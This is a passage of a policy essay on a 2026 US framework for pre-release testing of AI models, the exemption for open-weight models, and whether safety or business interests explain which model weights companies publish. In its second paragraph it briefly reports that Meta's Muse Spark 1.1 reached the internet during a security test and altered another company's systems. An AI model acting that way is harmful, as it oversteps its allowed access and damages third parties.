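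In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. On 4 August officials told companies that it would cover only closed models. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it includes a 30-day government review and does not restrict open models after their release (*Scoop*, 2026). The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

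The exemption soon looked temporary. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

The same day, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argued that publishing weights is a separate business decision and should not excuse a developer from reducing risks. During a security test, Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August and five days later promised to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy thought it made no sense to test the closed version and exempt the open one.

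The usual objection to testing an open model is that anyone can remove its safeguards. Testing is still worthwhile, but it should include a retrained version, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. It is harder to say what should happen when a model fails. MacCarthy would ban it and enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. This would deter ordinary businesses but do little about copies people already had.

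The exemption also created a commercial reason to publish weights. Fortune (2026) reported that it could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. There is no public evidence that the exemption influenced Meta's promise about version 1.2.

By mid-October the US government had imposed no general ban on Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, including limits on what public bodies may buy. In November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News (*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The restriction can slow the training of future models.

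### Cases that separate the explanations

Several decisions fit only the commercial explanation:

- Google DeepMind kept AlphaFold 3's weights from companies and cited commercial interests.
- Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max as a service although it scored no higher on Epoch's index than an open Qwen3 model.
- xAI promised to publish each Grok model on a schedule that took no account of danger.
- Moonshot required large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement for Kimi K3 but let anyone download it.

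Muse Spark Open comes close to joining them, though Meta did add safety training before publishing it.

Others fit only the safety explanation:

- OpenAI delayed GPT-2 when it had no product to protect.
- Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 for lack of testing while giving away a more capable version.
- Arc Institute, a non-profit, left dangerous viruses out of Evo 2's training data.

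Companies' fear of scandal could also count as a business interest. That fear may have influenced Meta, and OpenAI did want attention for GPT-2, but business interests are an unconvincing explanation for Arc Institute's choice.

The safety cases mostly involve a delay, one version of a model or one kind of training data, and no company gave up a large income in any of them. The commercial cases include flagship models and whole release schedules. Business interests therefore seem to better explain which leading language models a company publishes and when, while safety concerns explain many of the narrower limits. Some decisions fit neither explanation. For example, Meta delayed Behemoth, reportedly because the model was not good enough.

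The evidence does not show whether safety concerns or business interests better explain why the leading closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, Muse Wonder and Claude, were kept closed. It also doesn't show which better explains OpenAI's decision to release the weights of gpt-oss, because OpenAI judged the model to be below its danger limit and the model was also well behind GPT-5, which went on sale two days later.

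Anthropic has shown that it will give up some sales for safety, since it offers Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. But a company with no safety concerns would also have kept that model's weights private. Anthropic's older models are better evidence of why it withholds weights. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but Anthropic has not published the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model that scores 13 points below the open-weight gpt-oss on Epoch's index.
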